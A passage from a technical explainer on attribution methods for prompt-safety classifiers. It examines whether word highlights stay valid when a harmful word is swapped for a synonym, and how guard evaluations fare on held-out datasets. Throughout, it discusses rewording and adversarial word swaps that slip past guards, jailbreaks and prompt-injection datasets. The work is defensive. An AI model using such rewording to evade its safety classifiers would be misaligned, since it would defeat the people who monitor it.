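Here *x* contains all the numbers in the prompt's word vectors, *x*′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the prompt). In practice, a computer sums the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. The results should add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), and if they don't, more points are needed. Summing the results across a word's vector gives one score for the word.

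The toy classifier with word vectors has fixed weights of (4, −2), so its gradient is the same everywhere, and averaging it along the path from the baseline leaves it unchanged. With a vector of zeros as the baseline, "steal" at (0.9, 0.2) gets an attribution of 3.2, which is the sum of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for the first position and −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 for the second. "Pilfer" gets 2.8 and "swipe" 1.8. Shapley values that treat each word as a single player and represent its absence by zeros are the same, because the toy model scores only one word and that word receives the whole change in score.

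All three attributions are positive, although the classifier doesn't flag "swipe". A word must contribute at least 2 to raise the log-odds from their starting value of −2 to the threshold at zero, and "swipe" contributes only 1.8. A highlight on "swipe" would correctly show that the word pushed the prompt towards "unsafe", even though the prompt passed.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. They rise to 4.0, 3.6 and 2.6 if the baseline is a harmless word at (0.2, 0.8) instead of zeros. If the baseline is "pilfer", "steal" gets only 0.4. A reviewer needs this last number to know what replacing "steal" with "pilfer" would do, but a tool can compute it only if somebody has already thought of "pilfer".

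Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros for text because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, but they acknowledge that no real text consists of zeros. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead use the vector of the mask token, a placeholder that many language models see during pretraining. In one of their tests, replacing words with zeros left a classifier up to 10 points less accurate than masking the same words. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* still lists the choice of baseline as an open issue.

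Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also assign credit differently when a classifier's output depends on a combination of words. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. For inputs of 1 and 3, it returns 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If a classifier needs both a theft word and a target such as "passwords", the choice of method could determine which of the two words a reviewer sees highlighted.

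### Attention weights and trained word labels

Many networks, including all transformers, compute attention weights, which control how much each word's vector contributes to the next step of the calculation. Because the network already computes these weights, they are easy to display as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradient-based importance in BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. On seven binary classification datasets, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings. In one negative film review, the network put a lot of weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found different weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

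One likely reason is that the vector at "was" already contains information about its neighbours when the network applies attention. In simpler networks that process each word separately before averaging, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.81. Transformers mix information between words much more, so their attention weights are hard to assign to single words.

Other researchers have qualified this criticism. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that the weights are a noisy predictor of importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation and proposed four tests for when it can be used as one. In transformer experiments, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for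 language and vision transformers* found that explanations based purely on attention did notably worse than SHAP and gradient methods, while a method that combined attention with gradients and Shapley values was competitive with SHAP. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out a further drawback, which is that attention scores are always positive and so can't show that a word counted against the decision. This matters for prompt screening because a reviewer looking at "How do I stop someone stealing my passwords?" would want to know whether "stop" lowered the score.

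Some guards learn to label words directly instead of using this kind of calculation. The developer adds a second output layer, or head, to the network and trains it on prompts in which a person or another model has marked the harmful words. Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail produces its highlights this way. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes a related approach that learns word scores from a transformer's attention patterns. A trained head is fast and can produce tidy highlights, but it predicts which words an annotator would mark. Its labels need not reflect how each word affects the safety score, so a developer has to check that separately.

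### No score for an absent word

All these methods assign values only to words in the prompt. The explanation of the "steal" prompt has a value for "steal" and for "passwords" but none for "pilfer". A tool could list "pilfer" with a score of zero, but that zero would follow from Lundberg and Lee's rule for absent features and would not reflect how the classifier treats the word. As Burger and colleagues note, once someone replaces a word, the new explanation can't contain the original word, so the two lists differ even if the classifier treats the two words alike.

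LIME's neighbourhood has the same gap. LIME only deletes words, so it never samples the "pilfer" prompt, even though a person would call it a close neighbour of the "steal" prompt. The fitted linear model can't represent the new word, so it treats the "pilfer" prompt as the old prompt with "steal" missing. If the attributions in the running example came from LIME and the linear model fitted that prompt exactly, it would predict 0.93 − 0.55 = 0.38 for any replacement, whether "pilfer", "swipe" or "remember". Anchor rules, which are sets of words that nearly always suffice for the decision, likewise give no information about prompts that lack those words.

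The two toy classifiers give "steal" the same score and the same attribution, 3.2, but they differ on "pilfer", whose attribution is zero in the word-count model and 2.8 in the vector model.

In the vector model, the score of 3.2 for "steal" is the sum of 3.6 and −0.4. A reader who had those two parts and the vector (0.9, 0.2) could recover the weights 4 and −2 and calculate 2.8 for "pilfer" without running the classifier. Adding the parts into one score per word removes the information needed to predict the effect of a new word, even in this simple linear model. Real classifiers aren't linear and their vectors have hundreds of positions, so this method wouldn't work on them directly.

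### Samples that are unlike real prompts

A fresh attribution for the "pilfer" prompt includes a value for "pilfer", but that value can be wrong, partly because LIME and SHAP rely on the classifier's outputs for texts such as "How can my flatmate's", which hardly anyone would type and which training data rarely include. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on single words. The explanation for a word compares the classifier's output for that word with its output for the mask token. But the classifier never saw a mask token when it was trained for the task, so its output for the mask depends largely on factors such as its random initialization. Every explanation would then partly reflect those arbitrary factors.

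Pham and colleagues measured how much deleting words lowers classifiers' accuracy on three text datasets. Deleting one word, as leave-one-out does, lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME's samples, which lack about half the words on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that drop reflects lost evidence, because a film review without "terrible" contains less evidence of a bad film. Still, the comparison suggests that leave-one-out stays much closer to normal text than LIME does.

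Ambiguous substitutes are especially prone to this error because the classifier needs context to recognise them. When LIME deletes "passwords" and keeps "swipe", the classifier may interpret "swipe" in its harmless sense, and the regression then attributes the fall in the score to "passwords". "Steal" keeps its meaning without that context. The two prompts could therefore get quite different highlights even if the classifier interprets both correctly.

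Filling the gaps with plausible words makes the samples more natural but can introduce a new error. Pham and colleagues examined a method that replaces each word with suggestions from a language model and averages the results. It gave predictable words, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", attributions near zero regardless of how the classifier used them, because the language model usually put the same word back. Substitutes would have a similar problem. If the language model fills the gap left by "pilfer" with "steal", the toy classifier's log-odds rise from 0.8 to 1.2, and "pilfer" gets an attribution of −0.4 instead of 2.8, as if it made the prompt slightly less harmful. When a language model filled the gaps for LIME, the highlighted words mattered slightly more when Pham and colleagues removed them and retrained the classifier, but they agreed slightly less with the words people had marked.

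Hase and colleagues propose changing the classifier instead. During training, they added a copy of each text with most of its words removed and kept the original label, so that incomplete texts were no longer new to the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. A guard's developer might hesitate to use the method, because it trains the classifier to label fragments of harmful prompts as harmful, even when the fragments themselves are innocent. Hase and colleagues did not test the method on prompt safety.

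### Adding up the fragments of a rare word

The other source of error is that transformers split rare words into pieces. Gradient methods, and SHAP as people usually apply it to transformers, give each piece its own score, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores into one for the whole word. *DePass* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, notes that scores may spread across the pieces of a word, such as "Catal" and "onia" in "Catalonia".

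Suppose the tokeniser splits "pilfer" into "pil" and "fer", which score 0.25 and 0.20, and keeps "passwords" whole, with a score of 0.35. "Passwords" has the highest single score, but adding the pieces gives "pilfer" 0.45 and puts it first. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them because the word scores then still sum to the right total, and Islam and Surdeanu did the same when they applied SHAP to a prompt classifier. *Learning to Explain* takes the highest score among the pieces, which here would leave "pilfer" at 0.25, behind "passwords". The choice doesn't affect the score of a word that stays whole, such as "steal", so it matters mainly for rare words, which include many unseen terms.

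To combine the scores, we also need to know where each word begins and ends. *Explaining News Bias Detection* had to add rules for run-together strings such as "tuesdayquoting", and users who write slang or disguise their spelling will produce many of these.

Adding the pieces' attributions together doesn't correct for how SHAP computed them. If SHAP masks the pieces of "pilfer" separately, some of its samples contain "pil" without "fer", so the classifier scores half a word. This never happens with "steal", which is a single token. LIME avoids the problem if it deletes whole words, as it did in Islam and Surdeanu's comparison. A developer comparing explanations for familiar and unseen words should therefore mask whole words in SHAP too, or some of the difference will come from the tokeniser.

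## Whether an explanation carries over to a reworded prompt

The explanation of the "steal" prompt contains no score for "pilfer", but a reviewer can still use it to guess what the classifier will do with the "pilfer" prompt. Anchors are explanations written as explicit rules, which makes such guesses easy to check. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, define an anchor as a set of conditions under which changing the rest of the input rarely changes the model's decision. For text, the conditions are usually that certain words are present. An anchor for the running example might be the rule that if a prompt contains "steal", the classifier flags it.

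### Precision and coverage

The precision of an anchor is the share of matching inputs that get the same decision as the original. For a prompt *x* and a set of conditions *c*,

precision(*c*) = E[ 1(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)) ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z* | *c*)

Here *f* gives the label, not the score, *D*(*z* | *c*) is a distribution over inputs that meet the conditions, and 1(·) equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

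A rule that lists every word of the prompt has perfect precision but applies to almost no other prompts. The algorithm therefore looks for the shortest rule that reaches a target precision, usually 95%. At each step it adds the condition that raises precision most, and it estimates precision by running the model on sampled inputs.

Suppose a developer tries the "steal" rule on 200 new prompts. Fifty of them contain "steal", and the classifier flags 48 of those, so coverage is 25% and precision is 96%. The developer then collects 100 harmful prompts that use "pilfer", "swipe" and other substitutes. None contains "steal", so coverage is zero and precision is undefined. The developer cannot tell from the rule whether the classifier will flag five of these prompts or 80. If the developer pools all 300 prompts, coverage falls to 17% but precision stays at 96%, so tracking only precision would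 not reveal the change in vocabulary.

The words in an anchor are enough for a flag, but they may not be necessary, so a reviewer can't conclude that a prompt without "steal" will pass. The prompt may also have other valid anchors. If "flatmate's" and "passwords" together are nearly always enough for a flag, a rule built on those two words would also cover the "pilfer" prompt. But the algorithm favors short, precise rules, so when the training data contain a strong trigger word such as "steal", it will tend to return a rule based on that word, which doesn't cover prompts that use a substitute.

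Precision also depends on where the sampled inputs come from. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that answers questions about pictures, they found that, for one picture, it answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing "What". This usefully exposed a flaw in the model, but the 95% applies to questions that a simple language model generated. A "steal" rule might likewise do well on generated prompts and worse on real ones, because some real users ask what to do after a theft.

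LIME's explanations come with no stated range of inputs to which they apply. To compare them with anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues had to assume that a LIME explanation applies to every input within some distance of the original, and they tried various distances. On two datasets, about incomes and hospital readmissions, anchors were more precise at every level of coverage. Just two rules covered 65% of the inputs in one dataset and 81% in the other. No people took part in this comparison, and the data were tables, in which every row has the same columns, whereas sentences have no fixed column for a word that means theft.

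For text, coverage is far lower. In *REX*, Liu and Zhang (2022) computed anchors for two sentiment classifiers and tested them on 10,000 variations of each explained sentence. The anchors applied to only 5.1% and 5.7% of the variations, and were right on 93.5% and 91.1% of those. The variations were similar to the original sentence, so coverage of unrelated sentences would presumably be lower still.

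### People predicting a model's decisions

These figures assume that readers apply a rule literally. To find out what people infer from explanations, researchers ask them to predict a model's decisions. The designers of anchors published such a study in 2018, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out several weaknesses in it. Participants could decline to answer, which favours explanations that apply to few inputs. The study did not balance the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so participants could do well by guessing the correct label without understanding the model. It also had no baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations.

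Hase and Bansal corrected all three problems. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the decisions of one of two neural networks. One labelled film-review excerpts positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

One of the two tasks is close to the reviewer's problem. Participants saw an input, the model's decision and an edited version of the input, and predicted the decision on the edited version. The edits were equally likely to change the decision or leave it unchanged. Participants then repeated the task with an explanation of the original decision. In the other task, they studied 16 examples and predicted decisions on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.

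For film reviews, with both tasks combined, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point and anchors by 1.7 points, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are over nine points either way, so a real gain of ten points is still possible. For the income data, LIME gave a significant gain of 11.3 points. On edited inputs, across film reviews and income data, the only significant gain was 9.5 points, from a method that shows readers a similar example the model has learned. This is promising for reworded prompts, but it was one of ten comparisons and only just passed the usual significance threshold, so it could be due to chance.

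Individual reviews suggest that a word explanation helps when the edit keeps what mattered most to the decision. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME attributed this mostly to "funny" and "moment", with "sucks" counting only slightly against it. The edited review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment, and the decision stayed the same. With LIME or the similar example, five of six predictions were right, compared with three of six before.

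Another review began "A bittersweet film", and the anchor for its positive label was the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", so the anchor no longer applied, and the label became negative. LIME had given the three original words tiny scores and had not scored "devoid", so its explanation didn't suggest that the label would change. Only seven of 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

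A reviewer can therefore make a fair guess at the score of a prompt that replaces "flatmate" with "roommate", because the old word hardly affected the score and the new one probably won't either. The effect of replacing "steal" is much harder to guess, because that word contributed most to the score.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8. But the ratings didn't predict whether participants would guess the model's next decision correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So reviewers' liking for their highlights is weak evidence that the highlights help them anticipate the classifier's decisions.

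Liu and Zhang's user study suggests that people also apply rules where they don't hold. Liu and Zhang showed 19 computer science undergraduates five sentences with a sentiment classifier's decisions and anchors, then asked them to predict its decisions on ten variations of each sentence or answer "I don't know". With ordinary anchors, participants made a prediction 43.9% of the time and were right in 48.3% of those cases, no better than chance. For one sentence they were right only 18.1% of the time, so the anchor seems to have misled them.

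Liu and Zhang found that in 24.8% of answers, participants applied an anchor to a sentence it did not cover. Strictly read, these anchors apply only to sentences as long as the original, and participants ignored that limit. A reviewer who sees the "steal" rule and expects "pilfer" to trigger a flag is similarly applying the rule beyond what it covers. The reviewer may well be right about "pilfer", but the "steal" rule provides no evidence for it.

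Liu and Zhang's own method, REX, adds word order and distance to the rules. It can distinguish "He never fails in any exam" from a sentence in which "never" and "fails" are far apart, whereas ordinary anchors gave the same two words as the reason for opposite labels. With REX's rules, participants made predictions 68.8% of the time and were right in 87.3% of those cases. The gain is large, but the study used only five sentences and had no condition without explanations, and the variations came from the same generator that REX used to build its rules. More importantly for new vocabulary, a rule that requires "steal" to come shortly before "passwords" doesn't cover "pilfer".

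### Comparing explanations before and after a swap

A developer can also rerun the attribution method on the reworded prompt and compare the two explanations. If the classifier flags both prompts and the highlights are similar, with "pilfer" in place of "steal", the first explanation has carried over in a useful sense. Several research groups have studied this with reviews, news and other ordinary text. They replace words with near-synonyms, keep only the versions that leave the classifier's decision unchanged, and measure how much the ranking of words by importance changes. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

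Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, compared random word swaps with targeted swaps, chosen because they changed the explanation most. For a DistilBERT classifier on film-review sentences, with up to 10% of the words replaced, the average correlation between the old and new LIME rankings was 0.79 for random swaps and 0.64 for targeted ones. With 40% to 50% of the words replaced, it fell to 0.46 and 0.23. Integrated gradients gave similar results, falling from 0.80 to 0.47 for random swaps and from 0.65 to 0.31 for targeted ones.

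The figures for random swaps are probably the better guide to everyday prompts, because most new vocabulary doesn't come from people trying to mislead reviewers. Someone who writes "pilfer", for example, isn't trying to change which words are highlighted, since they will never see the highlighting. The worst-case figures are useful to an operator who worries about deliberate deception.

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) required the classifier's score, not only its label, to stay almost the same after the swap. Using 200 texts from each of three datasets, they searched the versions that met this condition for the one whose ranking differed most from the original text's. The table shows the correlations for a BERT classifier.

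| Attribution method | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The first row suggests that the test is partly responsible for LIME's very poor result. Two random rankings should have a correlation of about zero, but the figures in that row are negative, most likely because the search compares many versions and keeps the one with the lowest correlation. LIME's scores also vary somewhat from run to run, so the search can select versions whose correlation is low partly by chance. Integrated gradients and the other gradient method involve no random sampling, so their figures don't have this problem.

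A high correlation also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. A method that ignored the classifier and ranked words by their position in the sentence would score a perfect 1 whenever one word replaced another. Yin and colleagues also measured how far the classifier's output fell when they deleted the words that each method ranked highest. LIME, whose rankings changed most after synonym swaps, did best on this test on all three datasets.

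Burger and colleagues set out to separate LIME's own noise from the effect of the swaps. They criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples per LIME explanation, which exaggerates the noise, and for replacing the highest-ranked words, which automatically changes the explanation. They used 1,500 to 4,500 samples themselves, depending on text length, and did not replace the top-ranked words. They measured what share of the top words stayed at the top after the swaps. The next table shows this share, averaged over three classifiers, for the top five words in film reviews, the top three in descriptions of symptoms and the top two in sentences from a gender-bias dataset.

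| Text | Average length in tokens | Same text, LIME run again | Random swaps | Most damaging swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender-bias sentences | 11 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

In film reviews, the most damaging swaps removed 27% of the top words from LIME's list, but noise in LIME would have removed 17% even if the text had not changed. By simple subtraction, this noise accounts for roughly 60% of the loss in the two longer kinds of text and 40% in the short sentences. Random swaps added almost nothing to the noise in the longer texts. In the short sentences, they removed nearly as many top words as the chosen swaps did, perhaps because up to three swaps were allowed and three words are a large part of an eleven-word sentence.

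A one-line question to a chatbot is closer to the last row, and a long pasted document is closer to the first. If the highlight changes after a small rewording of a long document, a reviewer should first suspect LIME's sampling. Running LIME again on the unchanged document would show how much the highlight changes without any rewording.

Burger and colleagues also tried their method on 300 posts from a hate-speech dataset, the closest any of these experiments comes to harmful prompts. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. In one post they replaced "think" with "thinking", which already occurred elsewhere in the sentence, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so after the swap, deleting "thinking" removed two words. Some of the change in that explanation therefore comes from how LIME handles repeated words.

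Leaving the top-ranked words unchanged is a sensible way to isolate instability, but it excludes the case that matters most here, where the top-ranked word itself is replaced, such as "steal" with "pilfer". The experiments by Sinha and colleagues include such swaps, but they can't show whether the explanation changed because of the method or because the classifier uses the new word differently.

### A real change or an unstable method

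An accurate explanation has to change if the classifier's reasons change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting "steal" from the first prompt lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.38, and deleting "passwords" lowers it to 0.68. The "pilfer" prompt scores 0.80. Deleting "pilfer" lowers that only to 0.75, while deleting "passwords" lowers it to 0.20. The classifier flags both prompts but for different reasons, so a good explanation of the second should rank "passwords" first and "pilfer" far behind. A stability test would penalize this difference. A method that moved the old score for "steal" to "pilfer" would get a perfect result on the test but mislead the reviewer.

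If deleting "pilfer" instead lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.30 and deleting "passwords" lowered it to 0.55, the classifier would be responding to "pilfer" much as it did to "steal". An explanation that ranked "passwords" first would probably be wrong, and the developer should look for the fault in the attribution method. Deletions can mislead when words interact, as the earlier two-word examples show, but they test the classifier directly and require only a few queries.

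Keeping the label fixed does little to rule out a real change in how the classifier treats a sentence. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, DistilBERT labelled "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.98. After three word swaps, the sentence read "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT still labelled it negative, but with a confidence of 0.57. On average, DistilBERT's confidence in film-review sentences fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps.

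RoBERTa, a more robust model, kept its confidence at 0.98 throughout, but its LIME rankings changed about as much as DistilBERT's, with a correlation of 0.59 after the most damaging swaps to at most a tenth of the words. A loss of confidence can't explain that change, but the classifier could have reached the same confidence by relying on different words, just as a "pilfer" prompt can be flagged because of "passwords". For the same reason, Yin and colleagues' limit on changes in the score rules out some explanations but doesn't establish whether low stability comes from the model or from the attribution method. They acknowledge that this question needs further analysis.

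For the "pilfer" prompt, a developer can first rerun the method on the unchanged "steal" prompt to measure how much the highlighting varies between runs. The comparison between the two prompts should match words by position, so that "pilfer" is compared with "steal". If the highlighting differs more between the prompts than between runs, the deletions described above will usually show whether the classifier relies on different parts of the two prompts.

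### Swaps that change the decision

So far the classifier has flagged both prompts. If it instead flags the "steal" prompt but passes the version with a substitute for that word, a developer would want the explanation of the second decision to identify the substitute. Wang and Jia (2026) prove in *EnsembleSHAP* that it will under certain conditions.

Their method works only for classifiers that decide by a vote over random subsets of the words. A base classifier labels each subset of *k* words, and the most common label wins. For a text of *d* words and a winning label *y*, the score of word *i* is

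*a*ᵢ = (1/*d*) × P(a random subset gets label *y*, given that it contains word *i*)

The scores add up to the share of votes for *y*. They need almost no extra computation because the classifier has already counted the votes.

The seven-word "steal" prompt has 21 two-word subsets. If the base classifier labels a pair unsafe when it contains "steal" or "passwords", 11 pairs are unsafe, so the prompt is flagged by 11 votes to 10. "Steal" occurs in six pairs, all unsafe, so its score is 1/7 × 6/6 = 0.143. "My" also occurs in six pairs, but only two are unsafe, so its score is 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.048.

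Wang and Jia's theorem concerns an attacker who may change up to a fixed number of words. If the changes alter the winning label, at least a certain number of the changed words will be among the highest-ranked words in the new explanation. This is because a changed word can affect only the subsets that contain it. To overturn the vote, enough of those subsets must switch to the new label, which raises the changed words' scores for that label. The larger the original majority, the more subsets must switch, and the stronger the guarantee.

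The number guaranteed by the theorem can be zero, as it is when "steal" in the example is replaced with a slang word that the base classifier ignores. Only the six pairs with "passwords" are still unsafe, so the prompt passes by 15 votes to 6. The slang word's score for "safe" is 1/7 × 5/6 = 0.119, the same as the scores of "how", "can", "I", "my" and "flatmate's". The prompt passes because the base classifier ignores the slang word, and for the same reason the explanation doesn't distinguish that word from the harmless ones.

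The theorem also doesn't cover swaps that leave the decision unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that two flagged prompts will have similar highlights. When a swap does change the decision, reviewers would need to read the explanation of a prompt that passed, which they don't normally see.

Wang and Jia also tested the scores on real jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get it past a model's safeguards. The defence judged random parts of each prompt. Of the ten words EnsembleSHAP ranked highest, 66% belonged to the harmful request for one type of jailbreak, 43% for another and 38% for a third. LIME's figures were 65%, 34% and 33%. The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, which Wang and Jia applied to the base model because running it on the full voting system would have been too slow.

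Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use masking to detect altered texts instead of explaining them. Their method ranks the words of a text by importance and masks the top 20 one at a time. Each time, it measures how far the model's vector for the whole text moves:

*s*ᵢ = 1 − cos(**e**, **e**₋ᵢ)

where **e** is the vector of the full text and **e**₋ᵢ is the vector with word *i* masked. A small neural network then reads the importance and sensitivity of the words in order and decides whether somebody has tampered with the text.

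Tuck and Verma tested three datasets of reviews and news, three ways of altering text and two classifiers. Masking words moved the vectors of altered texts about 1.9 times as far as those of the originals, and the ratio was almost the same, 1.88, when the masked words were chosen at random. The altered text as a whole is therefore unusually sensitive to masking, and the substituted word isn't the only sign of alteration. Ranking words by gradients still helped the detector, which correctly identified between 76% and 92% of texts when the alterations were whole-word swaps.

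Half of the texts in these tests had been altered, and in practice the share would be much smaller. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text, and one prompt in a hundred is altered. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would catch nine of the ten altered ones and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The detector also needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples of altered text.

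An attribution can also help find the swapped word once a text has been flagged. In Yelp reviews with at most six altered words, the 20 words with the largest gradients included over 80% of the altered ones. This narrows the search in a long review, but most one-line prompts have fewer than 20 words, so the list would include every word in the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the detector would react to "pilfer". Tuck and Verma tested only alterations that had changed the classifier's decision, and they attribute the high sensitivity to the fact that such texts lie close to the boundary between two labels. A user who happens to write "pilfer" hasn't chosen the word for its effect on the classifier. If the prompt scores 0.05, far below the threshold, it isn't near the boundary, and the detector may not flag it as unusual.

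## Tests that would show whether explanations transfer

To test whether a classifier catches "pilfer", and whether reviewers can trust its highlights on such prompts, a developer needs prompts in which only the harmful word is new. Most published tests change much more than the harmful word. The table lists the main designs, starting with the least informative about new harmful words.

| Test design | What is new in the test prompts | What else tends to change |
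|---|---|---|
| Random split | Very little | Nothing systematic |
| Split by word overlap | Most of the words | Topic, style and length |
| Held-out dataset | The source | Format, topic, labelling rules and vocabulary |
| Held-out attack strategy | The way of disguising a request | Sometimes the request itself |
| Held-out expressions | The harmful phrases | Often the ideas they express |
| Matched pairs | The harmful term | Ideally nothing |

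### Random splits and word overlap

In a random split, the developer shuffles the labelled prompts, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this, usually five times, until every prompt has been tested. The test prompts contain few words that are missing from the training prompts. With a fifth of the prompts held back, a word that occurs in only one prompt has a 20% chance of being new at test time. For a word that occurs in two prompts the chance is 4%, and for a word as common as "steal" it is practically zero. Most of the unseen words will be rare names and typos, which are seldom what makes a prompt harmful.

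Developers can also sort test prompts by how many words they share with the training prompts. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two texts together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The "steal" and "pilfer" prompts share six of their seven words and contain eight different words in total, so their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. To score a whole test set, Islam and Surdeanu compare each test prompt with every training prompt and keep the highest value. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) used a related measure, the cosine similarity of word counts, and reported results separately for test texts with low and high similarity to the training data.

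Prompts with little overlap are a reasonable test of how a classifier copes with unfamiliar text in general, but a poor test of substitutes. The "pilfer" prompt has a similarity of 0.75 to the "steal" prompt, so it would count as familiar. So would "How can I protect my flatmate's passwords?", which is just as similar but harmless. *Memorization vs. Generalization* acknowledges that texts can overlap even when their meanings differ. "What's the easiest way to pilfer someone's login?" shares no words with the "steal" prompt, but if the classifier misses it, the developer can't tell whether the cause is "pilfer", "login" or the form of the question.

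### Leaving out a whole dataset

The standard way to make a test harder is to take the test prompts from a new source. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts range from office emails and everyday instructions to jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. Two datasets that used the same system prompt counted as one, which made 17 rounds.

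The drop mentioned earlier, from an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on left-out datasets, was for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test prompts, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training. The two accuracies come from different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

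| Dataset | Content | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play, mostly benign | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, mostly benign | 97.9% | 96.7% |
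| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, mostly benign | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result shows how format can cause a drop. Several attack datasets hide malicious instructions in emails, so without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data are malicious. The classifier then flagged 17.4% of the harmless Enron emails, probably in part because they were emails. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, which contains a secret password, so leaving Mosscap out removes that text from training along with the attackers' words.

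Classifiers can exploit such differences because sources are easy to recognise. A separate classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so for those eleven, the source determines the label. But this isn't the whole explanation, since Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts.

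Part of the fall in AUROC may also come from how Fomin computed it. The 0.912 figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold varied widely between rounds. An operator would face a similar problem with a new source of prompts, but setting the threshold badly is a different fault from failing to recognise a word.

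The result also depends heavily on which dataset is left out. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts, but when HarmBench was left out, it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's. A developer who ran only one of these tests could be satisfied or alarmed, depending on which one they ran.

Testing a detector on a new source can also change the task, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called ProtectAI v2 got a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 requests. *GuardNet* takes this as evidence of memorisation. But in Fomin's tests, what appears to be the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests. Its developers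 built it to find prompt injection, and the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests. The zero may therefore reflect a change of task more than a failure to generalise.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts. But the new prompts were also harder, because they placed the harm within a context, while the public prompts stated it openly.

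### Holding out an attack strategy

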